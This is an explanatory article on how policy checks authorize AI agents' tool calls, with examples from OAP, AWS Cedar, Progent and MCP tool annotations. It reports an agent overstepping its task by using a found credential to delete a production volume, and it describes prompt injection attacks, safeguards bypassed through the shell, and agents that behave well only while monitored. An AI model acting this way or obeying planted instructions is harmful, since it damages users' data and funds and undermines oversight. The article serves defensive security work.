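# Judging AI agent actions by their parameters and declared effects rather than by inferred intent

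## What a policy check can see, and why hidden goals are left out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step, calling tools to read files, query databases, run commands, send messages or move money. A policy check is software outside the model that reviews an action before it takes effect and allows it, denies it or escalates it to a person. The check can judge the action by what it affects, the values it carries and the effects someone has stated for it, or it can try to infer the model's goal. Many of the checks that companies and researchers described in 2026 judge the action and ignore the model's goals. This approach has a long history in computer security, but its drawback is that some actions look the same whether they are right or wrong.

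### From a request to a tool call

A language model by itself only produces text. The program that runs it, called the host, turns it into an agent by showing it definitions of tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its parameters. The host executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and hold that every such call needs authorization, even one that only reads data.

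Take a bookkeeping agent at a small firm. The owner asks it to pay a supplier's March invoice of 1,840 dollars and to email the supplier a confirmation. The agent makes three calls:

| Step | Tool | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_invoice` | file: "supplier-march.pdf" |
| 2 | `send_money` | to_account: "4471-0092"; amount: 1840.00; currency: "USD"; reference: "March invoice" |
| 3 | `send_email` | to: "billing@supplier.example"; subject: "Payment sent"; body: "We have paid your March invoice of 1,840 dollars." |

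The owner supplied the amount. The account number and the email address came from the invoice, and the agent wrote the reference line and the email. The three calls as written include no record of where each value came from, which is called its provenance.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a security company, describes how a request becomes a goal, then a plan, then a set of tool calls. Concrete values such as an amount and a recipient appear only at the end. Those values can differ from what the person asked for, and an approval of the plan may not cover them. Wu and colleagues therefore want to judge the finished call at what they call the execution boundary, the last point where the action can still be denied before it has an outside effect.

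### Where the check sits

A policy check at that boundary may be a fixed rule that runs as ordinary code and gives the same verdict for the same inputs. It may also be a model judge, which is a second language model whose verdicts can vary.

This arrangement is much older than language models. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, describes how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. It recommends a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to test completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which made it too large to qualify. Anderson assumes throughout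 that the user is malicious, so the monitor doesn't need to infer the user's motive to decide whether to allow an action.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats every credible action-level defence for agents as a reference monitor at the tool call, and uses the three requirements for a reference monitor as a checklist. A side channel, for instance, violates the requirement that the monitor run on every access. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, find that rules written into the agent's own prompt meet none of the three requirements. They also tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks were inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the command shell. The experiments show whether a boundary holds but do not measure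 how often attacks succeed.

A check's position also determines what information it has. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions and find the same trade-off in all of them. A check close to the model has the most context about the task but the least power to stop an action, because a call that takes another route bypasses it. A check close to the resource has the most power to stop an action but the least context. The bank could refuse the 1,840 dollars with certainty, but it receives only a valid credential, an account number and an amount, not the owner's request.

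### Three things called intent

Security vendors often promise that their products verify an agent's "intent". Ernstberger, in *Agent Intent*, a post for the vendor Kontext, advises asking which kind of intent a vendor means and what signal its product measures, because the word covers several things, three of which matter here.

The user's request is in the person's own words, not the agent's, and a check can read it if the host passes it along. But the request rarely settles everything. If the supplier sent a corrected March invoice, the owner's request doesn't specify which of the two to pay. Ernstberger cites a 2023 finding that human raters accepted only 32 percent of a language model's proposed readings of ambiguous English sentences. Newer models may well do better, though some of the ambiguity is in the sentences themselves, and no reader can remove it. Wu and colleagues, whose scheme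 compares each call with a structured record of the request, concede that a match does not show that the record captures what the person meant.

An agent also produces stated reasons, text that explains why it acts, such as "The invoice gives new bank details, so I will use those." This includes its chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers). A check can read this text too, but the text comes from the component being checked.

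A policy check has no direct access to the hidden goal, which is whatever the model is actually pursuing. Any claim about that goal is an inference from the agent's words and behaviour, and several incompatible goals can fit the same behaviour.

### The case for judging the action

If nobody can observe an agent's hidden goal, a rule that depends on it has to use a substitute, and the obvious substitutes are poor. Surapani and colleagues note that training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and that agents sometimes satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose. Even a model's real objective therefore does not reliably show what its user authorized, so they want the decision made outside the component that training has optimized.

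Stated reasons fail in different ways. They may be mistaken, as when an agent misreads an account number and sincerely explains that it is paying the supplier. They may also persuade whoever judges the action. Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor receives text that the agent controls, which gives a misled agent a way to argue its case. The finding concerns only what the monitor receives, and the monitor may still reject the argument. On hard limits, Ernstberger concludes that if a payment requires approval, a plausible explanation should not remove that requirement.

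The remaining argument is that the damage is the same whatever the cause. If the 1,840 dollars go to the wrong account, the money is gone and the supplier is still unpaid, whether the cause was an overeager agent, an honest mistake, an attacker's instruction or a misaligned model. Ernstberger recounts a real loss of this kind at Railway, a cloud hosting service. An agent working on a staging task, away from the live system, hit a credential problem, searched for another access token, found one with broad authority and used it to delete a production storage volume. The token was valid, and Railway's interface accepted the call. He attributes the deletion to the agent's destructive interpretation of a harmless task and mentions no attacker.

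Attackers can still get in through *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in content that an agent reads in order to redirect it. A line in the supplier's PDF might tell the agent to send payment to a different account, or to forward the firm's other invoices to an outside address. The attack works because the same model receives the owner's request and the file's contents and, according to Li and colleagues, cannot tell them apart. Surapani and colleagues regard this as a failure of authority more than of language, because the agent uses the owner's permissions on behalf of a stranger. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy. On this view, what the agent can do after obeying the planted sentence matters more than whether a filter recognizes the sentence as malicious.

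The drawback of leaving hidden goals out is that an agent that complies only while monitored can pass every check on its individual actions, and no credential check will expose it. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge this and assign the problem to alignment research, which deals with what an agent will try to do, whereas authorization limits what it may do. They add that neither field currently specifies which guarantees the other may rely on. They also value training models to resist planted instructions, as a first filter that reduces the number of bad proposals. But they think this training can't be the final safeguard, because a model complies with it only with some probability and an attacker can try again.

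### The same call for a different purpose

Ernstberger favours judging the action, but he raises the objection that a database read, an email or a shell command can be routine in one session and dangerous in another. The payment to account 4471-0092 is correct if the supplier owns that account and a loss if a fraudster altered the invoice, yet the call is identical in both cases.

Surapani and colleagues work through a similar case. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The agent proposes to send the email. A check wrapped around the email tool can read the recipient's address and enforce a rule against outside recipients, but it cannot distinguish this email from one the user requested. A gateway at the email service has the same limitation. Without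 further information, it must refuse all outside email or let this one through. A check with access to the user's request and the provenance of the parameters has better grounds for refusing, since the user authorized the agent only to read a calendar and the instruction to send came from an untrusted source.

The good and bad calls in these examples differ in who owns the account, what the user asked for, or where a value came from. These facts lie outside the call, but none of them is the model's hidden goal. The objection is therefore strong against checks that look only at parameters, but it does not refute the argument against guessing at hidden goals.

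But the outside facts are hard to get. *Kairos* (2026) observes that a monitor can only approximate provenance and cannot specify in advance everything a user will want, so a monitor that can only allow or deny has to err either by refusing legitimate work or by letting attacks through. *Kairos* proposes holding an effect back and validating it before release. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. According to Surapani and colleagues, studies almost always omit the false-positive rate, and without it a check that denies everything looks perfect.

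### Who states what an action does

The name `send_money` and its parameters only describe the action. A check that judges an action before it runs relies on a declared effect, which is somebody's statement of what the action will do, and the actual effect may differ.

The tool's author is the natural person to make that statement, in the tool's description and schema. Surapani and colleagues list three ways this can go wrong. A malicious author can write a description that tricks the model into misusing the tool. An honest author can leave out important information, as when a messaging tool's schema doesn't specify who may receive a message. The code can also change while the description stays the same.

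Operators, the organizations that deploy agents, can write their own declarations and rules. They know their business better than a tool's author does, but they can forget things. *Agenra* (2026), a language for such rules with a formally verified core, acknowledges that the application has to define tool schemas and effects correctly, and that the monitor cannot enforce a rule nobody wrote. Even a correct rule can fail if its data is wrong. If the firm's supplier directory lists a fraudster's account, a check that compares `to_account` with the directory will approve the payment.

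A gateway, a server through which an organization routes its agents' calls, can classify actions for many tools at once. It usually works from names, endpoints and schemas, so tool authors' errors in these carry over into its classifications. For example, it would classify a tool named `update_record` as an update even if the tool overwrites the whole file.

Some designers monitor what a tool does as it runs, rather than relying on its declared effects. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests for files and network connections that a running program makes to the operating system, and can block a harmful operation inside a tool whose call looked fine. But at this level, the bookkeeping agent's payment appears only as a network connection to the bank, which doesn't show whether the owner owed the money.

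Finally, the agent can declare the effects of its own call, for example by labelling a command as read-only. This takes little effort, but it makes the check rely indirectly on the agent's stated reasons again. In their checklist for organizations about to deploy an agent, Surapani and colleagues ask whether the authorization of any operation depends on the model being truthful about its intent. They believe that most deployments cannot yet give a satisfactory answer, but they base this on their reading of the literature and did not audit any production systems.

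A rule about an action's parameters can still rely on the agent's own description of what it is doing. For example, a rule that permits any payment whose `reference` field mentions an invoice has this flaw, because the agent writes that field and could put "March invoice" on any payment. A rule that permits payments of up to 2,000 dollars to accounts in the supplier directory avoids the problem, because it compares the agent's values with a limit and a list that the agent did not write.

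## Fixed rules over parameters: Open Agent Passport and Amazon's AgentCore Policy

Someone has to write a rule that compares a payment with a limit and a supplier list, and software has to run it before every payment. The Open Agent Passport (OAP) is an open specification for software that runs such rules. Uchibeke (2026) presents and tests it in *Before the Tool Call*. Uchibeke also founded APort Technologies, which develops the reference version.

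### The authorization function

The core of OAP is one function:

`authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)`

T is the tool call, with its parameters and context. P is the agent's passport, a digitally signed record of what the agent may do and within what limits, such as making payments of up to 5,000 dollars each. Π is a policy pack, a set of rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and a signed log entry L.

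For the bookkeeping agent's payment of 1,840 dollars, the function would go through these steps:

1. Deny the call unless the passport is active.
2. Deny it unless the passport lists the capability that the call needs, here making payments.
3. Look up the policy pack for payments, and deny the call if there is none.
4. Deny it if the passport's assurance level is below the pack's minimum. The level records how thoroughly someone has verified the identity behind the agent, from self-attestation up to bank statements.
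5. Evaluate the pack's rules, typically three to eight of them. Each rule describes a violation, such as an amount above the passport's limit, and the first match denies the call.
6. Escalate the call if the passport requires approval.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

Every denial includes a reason code, such as `oap.limit_exceeded`, which the agent can pass on to the user. The rules in a pack can only deny, so permission has to come from the passport. Step 6 is in the specification but not in the reference software, so an organization that wants a person to approve payments must build that part itself.

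Uchibeke requires five properties of any such function. It must be deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same decision, and complete, so every valid input produces a decision. It must fail closed, denying the call when the passport is invalid or the rules are unavailable. It must also be non-bypassable, so no call runs without an allow decision, and auditable, so every decision leaves a signed log entry.

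Four of these properties follow from the algorithm. The rules use only comparisons and list membership, with no loops and no language model, so evaluation always finishes and gives the same result for the same input. Every branch returns a signed decision. Non-bypassability instead depends on the host calling the function before each tool runs. The coding agents that Li and colleagues tested lacked this property.

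### The Vault contest

Uchibeke's main evidence comes from Vault, a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. It has five tiers, with a prize of 5,000 dollars for beating the hardest. By March 2026, participants had triggered 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions. The comparison that Uchibeke stresses is between the easiest tier, with high limits and no restriction on recipients, and the hardest:

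| | Tier 1 (permissive rules) | Tier 5 (restrictive rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by OAP | 586 | 1,911 |
| Denials by OAP | 5 | all |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6 percent) | 0 |

Seven of the Tier 1 successes happened during a trial period before OAP was fully in place. Nearly all the resistance attackers met in Tier 1 came from the model itself, which declined to propose a transfer in 202 attempts.

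The Tier 5 result is weaker than it looks because that tier's passport, as Uchibeke describes it, has no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars. It would refuse every transfer, including one the account holder wanted. The result confirms that persuading the model doesn't change the verdict, but any system that blocked all transfers would have scored just as well. Participants also chose their own tiers, so the two groups may differ. The contest had attackers but no ordinary customers, so it can't give a false-positive rate. Across all tiers, 412 denials were for a forbidden recipient, which is closer to how a firm would use such rules.

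The check took a median of 53 milliseconds on APort's servers, excluding network time, and 174 milliseconds on a local machine, where each check had to start a separate Python process.

### One action, one form

A rule that compares values depends on how the agent writes them. Suppose that an operator has forbidden payments to account 9902-1187, which belongs to a known fraudster, and that the bank ignores hyphens and capital letters. The agent could write the same payment in two ways:

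| Call | to_account | amount | currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "9902-1187" | 1840.00 | "USD" |
| B | "99021187" | 1840 | "usd" |

The bank would carry out A and B identically, but a rule that forbids the text "9902-1187" blocks A and allows B. A list of permitted accounts can cause the opposite error. If the list has a supplier's account number with its hyphen and the agent leaves the hyphen out, the rule refuses a legitimate payment.

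*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes converting every call into a *Canonical Action Representation* before evaluating any rule. The conversion keeps the details that affect execution and discards the agent's explanations and chain of thought. It also fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order. The resulting representation contains the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the context and the "blast radius", meaning how much the action could affect. A hash function then computes a short fingerprint of the representation. In Fatmi's example, a written instruction to deploy a payments service to production and two differently worded tool calls for the same deployment all get the same fingerprint.

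For the payments above, a converter could remove hyphens, capitalize currency codes and count money in cents. Both calls would become a payment of 184,000 US cents to account 99021187, and one rule would stop both.

Somebody still has to decide which differences matter. Fatmi acknowledges that the design assumes a complete schema, so a spelling that nobody anticipated is treated as a separate action. The conversion can also merge too much. One of Fatmi's examples removes a space from the end of an email, which is harmless, but on many systems a file name with a trailing space refers to a different file. In Fatmi's own test on one workstation, all 10,000 runs produced the same fingerprint, and the whole decision took a median of about 2 milliseconds. The matching fingerprints show that the conversion is repeatable, but the test used a fixed schema and controlled variations, so it doesn't show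 how often real agents would produce a variation that the converter misses.

The fingerprint also helps ensure that the action executed is the one the check approved. Wu and colleagues point out that a policy language's verdict does not guarantee this by itself, because a parameter may change between the check and execution. In Fatmi's design, the component that executes actions accepts only a signed permission with the matching fingerprint, and it normally accepts each permission once. In the test, none of a million duplicate requests caused a second execution. This prevents an agent that retries a payment after a timeout from paying twice. But two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier need something to tell them apart, such as an invoice number, or the second will look like a duplicate.

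### AgentCore Policy and its Cedar rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a check of this kind as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its release on 3 March 2026. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which checks each one against the customer's rules before the tool runs. The gateway also logs every decision, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

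The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization. Each rule begins with `permit` or `forbid` and specifies the caller, the tool, the gateway and any conditions. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway allows a call only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. It therefore denies any call that matches no rule. No rule refers to another, so their order makes no difference.

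A `forbid` rule is useful even though the gateway denies everything by default, because it still applies if somebody later writes a `permit` rule that is too broad. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency stop, a `forbid` rule without conditions that disables every tool on the gateway.

The following rule lets the bookkeeping agent pay two suppliers up to 2,000 dollars at a time:

```
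permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BankTool___send_money",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/books"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "bookkeeping-agent" &&
  ["44710092", "55180340"].contains(context.input.to_account) &&
  context.input.currency == "USD" &&
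  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 200000
};
```

The rule assumes a version of `send_money` that takes whole cents. AWS's *Schema constraints* maps whole numbers to a type that Cedar compares directly, and fractions to a separate decimal type. The rule also requires an amount above zero, since a negative amount would otherwise satisfy the limit.

Here are three calls in US dollars from the agent's own login:

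| Call | to_account | amount_cents | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "44710092" | 184000 | Allow | All conditions hold |
| 2 | "99021187" | 184000 | Deny | The account is not on the list |
| 3 | "44710092" | 260000 | Deny | The amount is over the limit |

Call 1 pays the March invoice. Call 2 could come from an invoice with a planted account number, and the rule blocks it. The rule also blocks call 3, which pays a genuine invoice for 2,600 dollars, so the owner has to pay it by hand or raise the limit. If the owner later falls out with the supplier and adds a `forbid` rule for account 44710092, call 1 fails too, wherever the new rule appears in the file.

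Because the gateway denies calls by default, `read_invoice` and `send_email` each need their own `permit` rule if they pass through it too. Otherwise, the agent can't even open the invoice. The rule also can't look up account numbers in the firm's supplier directory, so someone must copy them into the rule and keep them current. Nor can it remove hyphens. AWS's *Limitations* notes that Cedar has no regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and offers only a wildcard. A wildcard in "4471*0092" would accept the hyphen, but also any other characters in the middle. The account number therefore has to be converted to a standard form before the gateway evaluates the call.

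### Checking the rules themselves

AWS also lets customers describe a rule in English and has a language model translate it into Cedar. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that Cedar suits this because software can check the resulting rule mathematically. Such a check can find rules that always apply, prohibitions that cancel a permission, and rules that never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. It can also report which tools become easier to use after an edit. In one of AWS's examples, an added condition looks like a restriction but lets more orders through.

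These checks can't show whether a consistent rule is the one the customer wanted. For example, AWS's own documentation describes a refund rule for "$500 or less", but the code tests for less than 500, so the gateway would deny a refund of exactly $500. An AWS sample for transfers "up to $10,000" has the same error. Neither rule is contradictory, so a person or a test case has to catch the mistake. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which evaluates tools with a different rule language, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing rules with scenarios written by someone else, and deliberately altering the rules to see whether the tests detect the changes.

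### Progent, an earlier academic system

Before either of these products, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used much the same logic. Its rules cover tool names and parameters, and it applies prohibitions first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It differs in that a language model drafts the rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary code (a solver for logical formulas) then checks whether a change would permit any new call. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect automatically, while the others require approval.

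In the paper's current version, Progent reduces the share of prompt injections that succeed from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a test set of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second test set, ASB. These tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5 percent, and human review of the rules reduced it to zero. Only 6 percent of changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped all the attacks on ASB.

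*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent covers only tool calls, not attacks on the agent's written answers, and that its rule updates depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. Shi and colleagues concede the first point. The solver addresses the second only if whoever reviews the expansions rejects the bad ones.

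### What fixed rules gain and what they cost

The main advantage of fixed rules is that an agent can't change a verdict by finding a better argument. Anyone can rerun a logged call and get the same answer, or run last month's calls against a new rule to see what it would have blocked. The log also records a readable reason, such as an amount over the limit. Rules about parameters can express business limits that other defences miss. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent with a 100-dollar limit that tries to charge 500 dollars. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, would let the charge through because the network connection is permitted. Finished rules also avoid the cost of the tokens that a model judge uses for every decision.

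The main drawback is that someone has to foresee each case. Uchibeke describes OAP's rules as static, and they can't require, for example, both approval by the caller's manager and an amount below a 30-day average. Some rules also depend on the current state of a system, such as whether a file already exists. OAP evaluates each call separately, so an agent could split a large payment into several small ones. AWS has added a language called Dogwood, which accepts all valid Cedar rules. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, it can also count calls or add up amounts within a session. InfoQ (2026) reports that rules with such conditions lose the mathematical checks that were a main argument for Cedar.

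Tight rules also block legitimate work. Shi and colleagues found that Progent either preserved the share of ordinary tasks completed or reduced it slightly, depending on the model. A cruder defence in the same comparison, which removed whole tools regardless of their parameters, reduced task completion more and stopped fewer attacks. This is good evidence for writing rules about parameters rather than tools alone.

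Blocking an action can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines tools that accept a forbidden change without returning an error. The agent then continues from a corrupted record and fails. A rule that blocks the change can prevent this failure, but only when the tool would silently accept the change, the tasks lead agents to attempt it, and the rule can recognize the violation from the state of the system.

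*POLAR* (2026) shows both effects. It vetoes calls according to a formal model of the available tools and how reversible their actions are. On airline tasks with a small model, qwen3-8B, the veto raised the average task score from 0.351 to 0.462. Scores fell on retail tasks, most of all with a larger model, gpt-oss-120B. The likely explanation is that the veto refused legitimate customer requests because they were hard to reverse. The log contains 1,745 blocked decisions, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless, so the number of mistaken refusals is unknown.

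## Effects declared by the tool's author: annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Anyone who writes a Cedar rule for `send_money` has to know what the tool does. That is easy when a firm has three tools, but hard when its agent connects to hundreds written by outside developers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives these developers a standard place to declare what their tools do.

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as a common interface between agents and tools. A provider runs an MCP server, which offers one or more tools. The host (often called the client in MCP's documents) fetches each tool's name, description and input schema from the server and sends the model's calls back to it. MCP's official registry is a public directory of servers. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports 16,548 servers there on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August.

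Since March 2025, authors have also been able to attach four annotations to a tool. Each is true or false, and a tool whose author leaves one out gets the default:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What the default assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | The tool changes something |
| `destructiveHint` | The change may destroy or overwrite, rather than only add | true | The tool may destroy data |
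| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same parameters has no further effect | false | A repeated call acts again |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true | The tool reaches outside |

An unlabelled tool gets the most cautious default for each annotation. `destructiveHint` applies only to a tool that isn't read-only. In MCP, a destructive change is one that isn't additive, so deleting a record is destructive but creating one isn't.

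### From annotations to allow or ask

A host can use a short fixed rule to turn these values into a decision. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which traced the source code of 41 open-source hosts, describes the rule in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex CLI runs a tool without asking the user if the tool is labelled non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world (the opposite of open-world). Otherwise, it asks the user first.

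Here is how that rule would treat the bookkeeping agent's tools, with a fourth tool that adds a line to the firm's own ledger:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | true | false | true | false | Allow |
| `add_ledger_entry` | false | false | false | false | Allow |
| `send_email` | false | false | false | true | Ask |
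| `send_money` | false | true | false | true | Ask |
| Any unlabelled tool | false | true | false | true | Ask |

`idempotentHint` plays no part in these verdicts. It bears on retries: after a timeout, the host can safely repeat `read_invoice` but not `send_money`.

Some of these labels are debatable. `read_invoice` opens a file on the firm's own disk, so its author might reasonably call it closed-world, even though a supplier wrote the file and a planted account number would arrive through this tool. An author could also label `send_money` non-destructive under MCP's definition, because a payment adds a transaction and deletes nothing. Only the open-world label would then make Codex CLI ask for approval.

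### Why hosts may not rely on the labels

A tool labelled read-only can still delete files. The specification therefore states that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The Java library's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and instructs clients never to base a decision about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

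The maintainers describe the origin of this rule in a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore such flags. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

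The defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A host that follows them already treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous, so a label warning of danger changes nothing. An annotation affects the host's decision only when it makes the host less careful, for example by letting it skip a confirmation question or retry a call, and such an annotation can do harm if it is false.

Each host decides what counts as a trusted server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their annotations, and the maintainers think it can base policy on them. But they also report that most clients trust any installed server, so those clients treat the company's server the same as one that a user found on the internet.

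The maintainers see confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations. They also suggest feeding the hints into a policy engine that compares them with other evidence, so that one wrong hint doesn't determine the decision. Annotations don't enforce anything or help a model resist prompt injection. A label on one tool also can't describe a risk that comes from combining tools. For example, searching a mailbox is harmless unless the same agent can also send data out. For guarantees, the maintainers recommend network controls and sandboxing.

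They also propose a test for new annotations. If a label is useful only when it is true, it is a contract rather than a hint, and belongs in the authorization layer or the runtime. The test is sensible, but `readOnlyHint` may not pass it, because skipping a confirmation for a tool labeled read-only is safe only if the tool really is read-only.

### How many tools have annotations

Three counts from 2026 differ widely, mainly because they cover different servers.

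Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, searched GitHub for MCP projects, ranked them by stars and screened them by hand until they had 100 servers, then connected to each one to retrieve its tool definitions. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the registry's locally run npm packages and tried to start each one once, without credentials. Only 195 started. In the largest count, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested a tool list from all 9,234 remote servers in the registry, and 4,838 returned at least one tool.

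| Count | Servers | Tools | Tools with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 325 (17.5 percent) |
| Afsar | 195 from a random draw | 2,766 | 1,140 (41.2 percent) |
| Trofimov and Novikov | 4,838 remote servers | 98,291 | 74.0 percent |

The last figure depends heavily on one publisher, which supplied 45 percent of all the tools and set all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8 percent. Afsar found a similar pattern on a small scale. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. This suggests that annotations often come from a template or a habit more than from a decision about the particular tool.

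Trofimov and Novikov found `destructiveHint` on 65.8 percent of tools, but most of those tools were also labelled read-only, which makes the hint irrelevant. Only 12.9 percent of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1 percent declared a destructive operation.

None of the three teams checked whether the annotations were true. Shi, Fu and colleagues recorded only whether the annotations field was present, and the other two teams read the values but didn't call the tools to test them. Even if the annotations are accurate, an operator who wants a label on every tool will need another source for many of them, such as a classifier.

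### How often the declarations are true

The closest large study, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares tools' written descriptions with the code behind them. It covers 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. A program follows each tool's code through its helper functions and collects sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then answers two separate questions, whether the description and the code agree and whether they conflict. If the answers differ, the model makes a final judgment from both lines of reasoning.

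The checker flagged 1,907 (11.2 percent) of the 17,030 tools that had both a description and usable code as inconsistent. The researchers examined 400 verdicts by hand and found 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools and 5 misses among 200 that had passed. If those error rates hold for the whole set, the true share is closer to 13 percent, because the checker passed far more tools than it flagged. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only five misses.

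Most of the mismatches would not cause a policy check to misjudge a tool's danger. In the most common kind, which made up 35.4 percent of mismatches, the description promised functions the code lacked. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8 percent of mismatches, or about 3 percent of the tools checked. One tool offered to convert a "local PDF file" but uploaded the file to an outside service. Some overclaims were also dangerous, such as a trading tool's description that promised the user would have to approve each order when the code submitted orders directly.

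The study did not test the four annotations or run the tools. An author who describes a tool carelessly may also set its hints carelessly, but the 11.2 percent is not an error rate for hints.

Yao and colleagues come closer to such a rate. They started with 17,554 eligible code repositories from the registry, took the 200 with the most stars and 800 others at random, and read the code without running it. A program flagged tools that looked destructive, and two language models classified a sample of 366, with a third model settling disagreements. A tool counted as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The models judged 269 tools destructive. Two people checked 60 of the classifications and, in 58 of them, agreed with the models on how the tool obtained confirmation.

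After weighting, 5.4 percent of these destructive tools were labeled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. The flagging program missed the large majority of destructive tools, and allowing for those raises the figure to at least 10.6 percent. But some of these labels may be correct. For example, a tool that sends email is destructive by Yao and colleagues' definition but may be additive by MCP's. The human reviewers also thought that the models had classified some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

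### Labels that hosts ignore

The same audit shows that false labels are a smaller problem than hosts that ignore labels. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95 percent confidence interval, 82 to 95). About 70 percent have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive annotation, and 20 percent have only the annotation. Most of the rest accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself by setting a parameter such as `confirm=true`.

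That leaves the decision to the host, and 32 of the 41 hosts have no approval step in their default setup. Seven prompt for approval before ordinary calls, though one of them, VS Code, skips the prompt for tools labelled read-only. Codex CLI follows the rule described above, and one host leaves the decision to a model judge. Adding a destructive label to a tool changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts.

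The researchers also tried this with a live server whose tool deletes notes. They asked an agent to delete one note and planted an instruction to delete another, titled "tax records 2025". They used five inexpensive models and four software kits for building agents. One model never deleted the second note, and the other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs. When the tool had only a destructive annotation, the annotation was correct each time but nothing acted on it, and all 180 attempts at the planted deletion succeeded.

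Yao and colleagues paired each sampled destructive tool with each of 25 applications and found that 60.7 percent of these pairs run without any enforced approval. If every host followed the specification's defaults and asked about any tool not labelled safe, that share would fall to 5.4 percent. But for tools that had looked destructive and turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. Users who face that many questions may stop reading them, which the audit did not measure. The audit also covers default settings rather than real deployments, where operators may have switched approval on. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the current share of destructive pairs that run without enforced approval from 60.7 to 47.5 percent.

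### One label for every call

Even a true label that every host respected would have a limitation. The author attaches it to the tool, before anyone knows the parameters. Suppose that the bookkeeping agent also has a tool called `run_sql`, which sends a query to the firm's database:

| Call | `query` | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE paid = 0` | Lists unpaid invoices |
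| B | `INSERT INTO notes (body) VALUES ('Called supplier')` | Adds a note |
| C | `DELETE FROM invoices` | Deletes every invoice |

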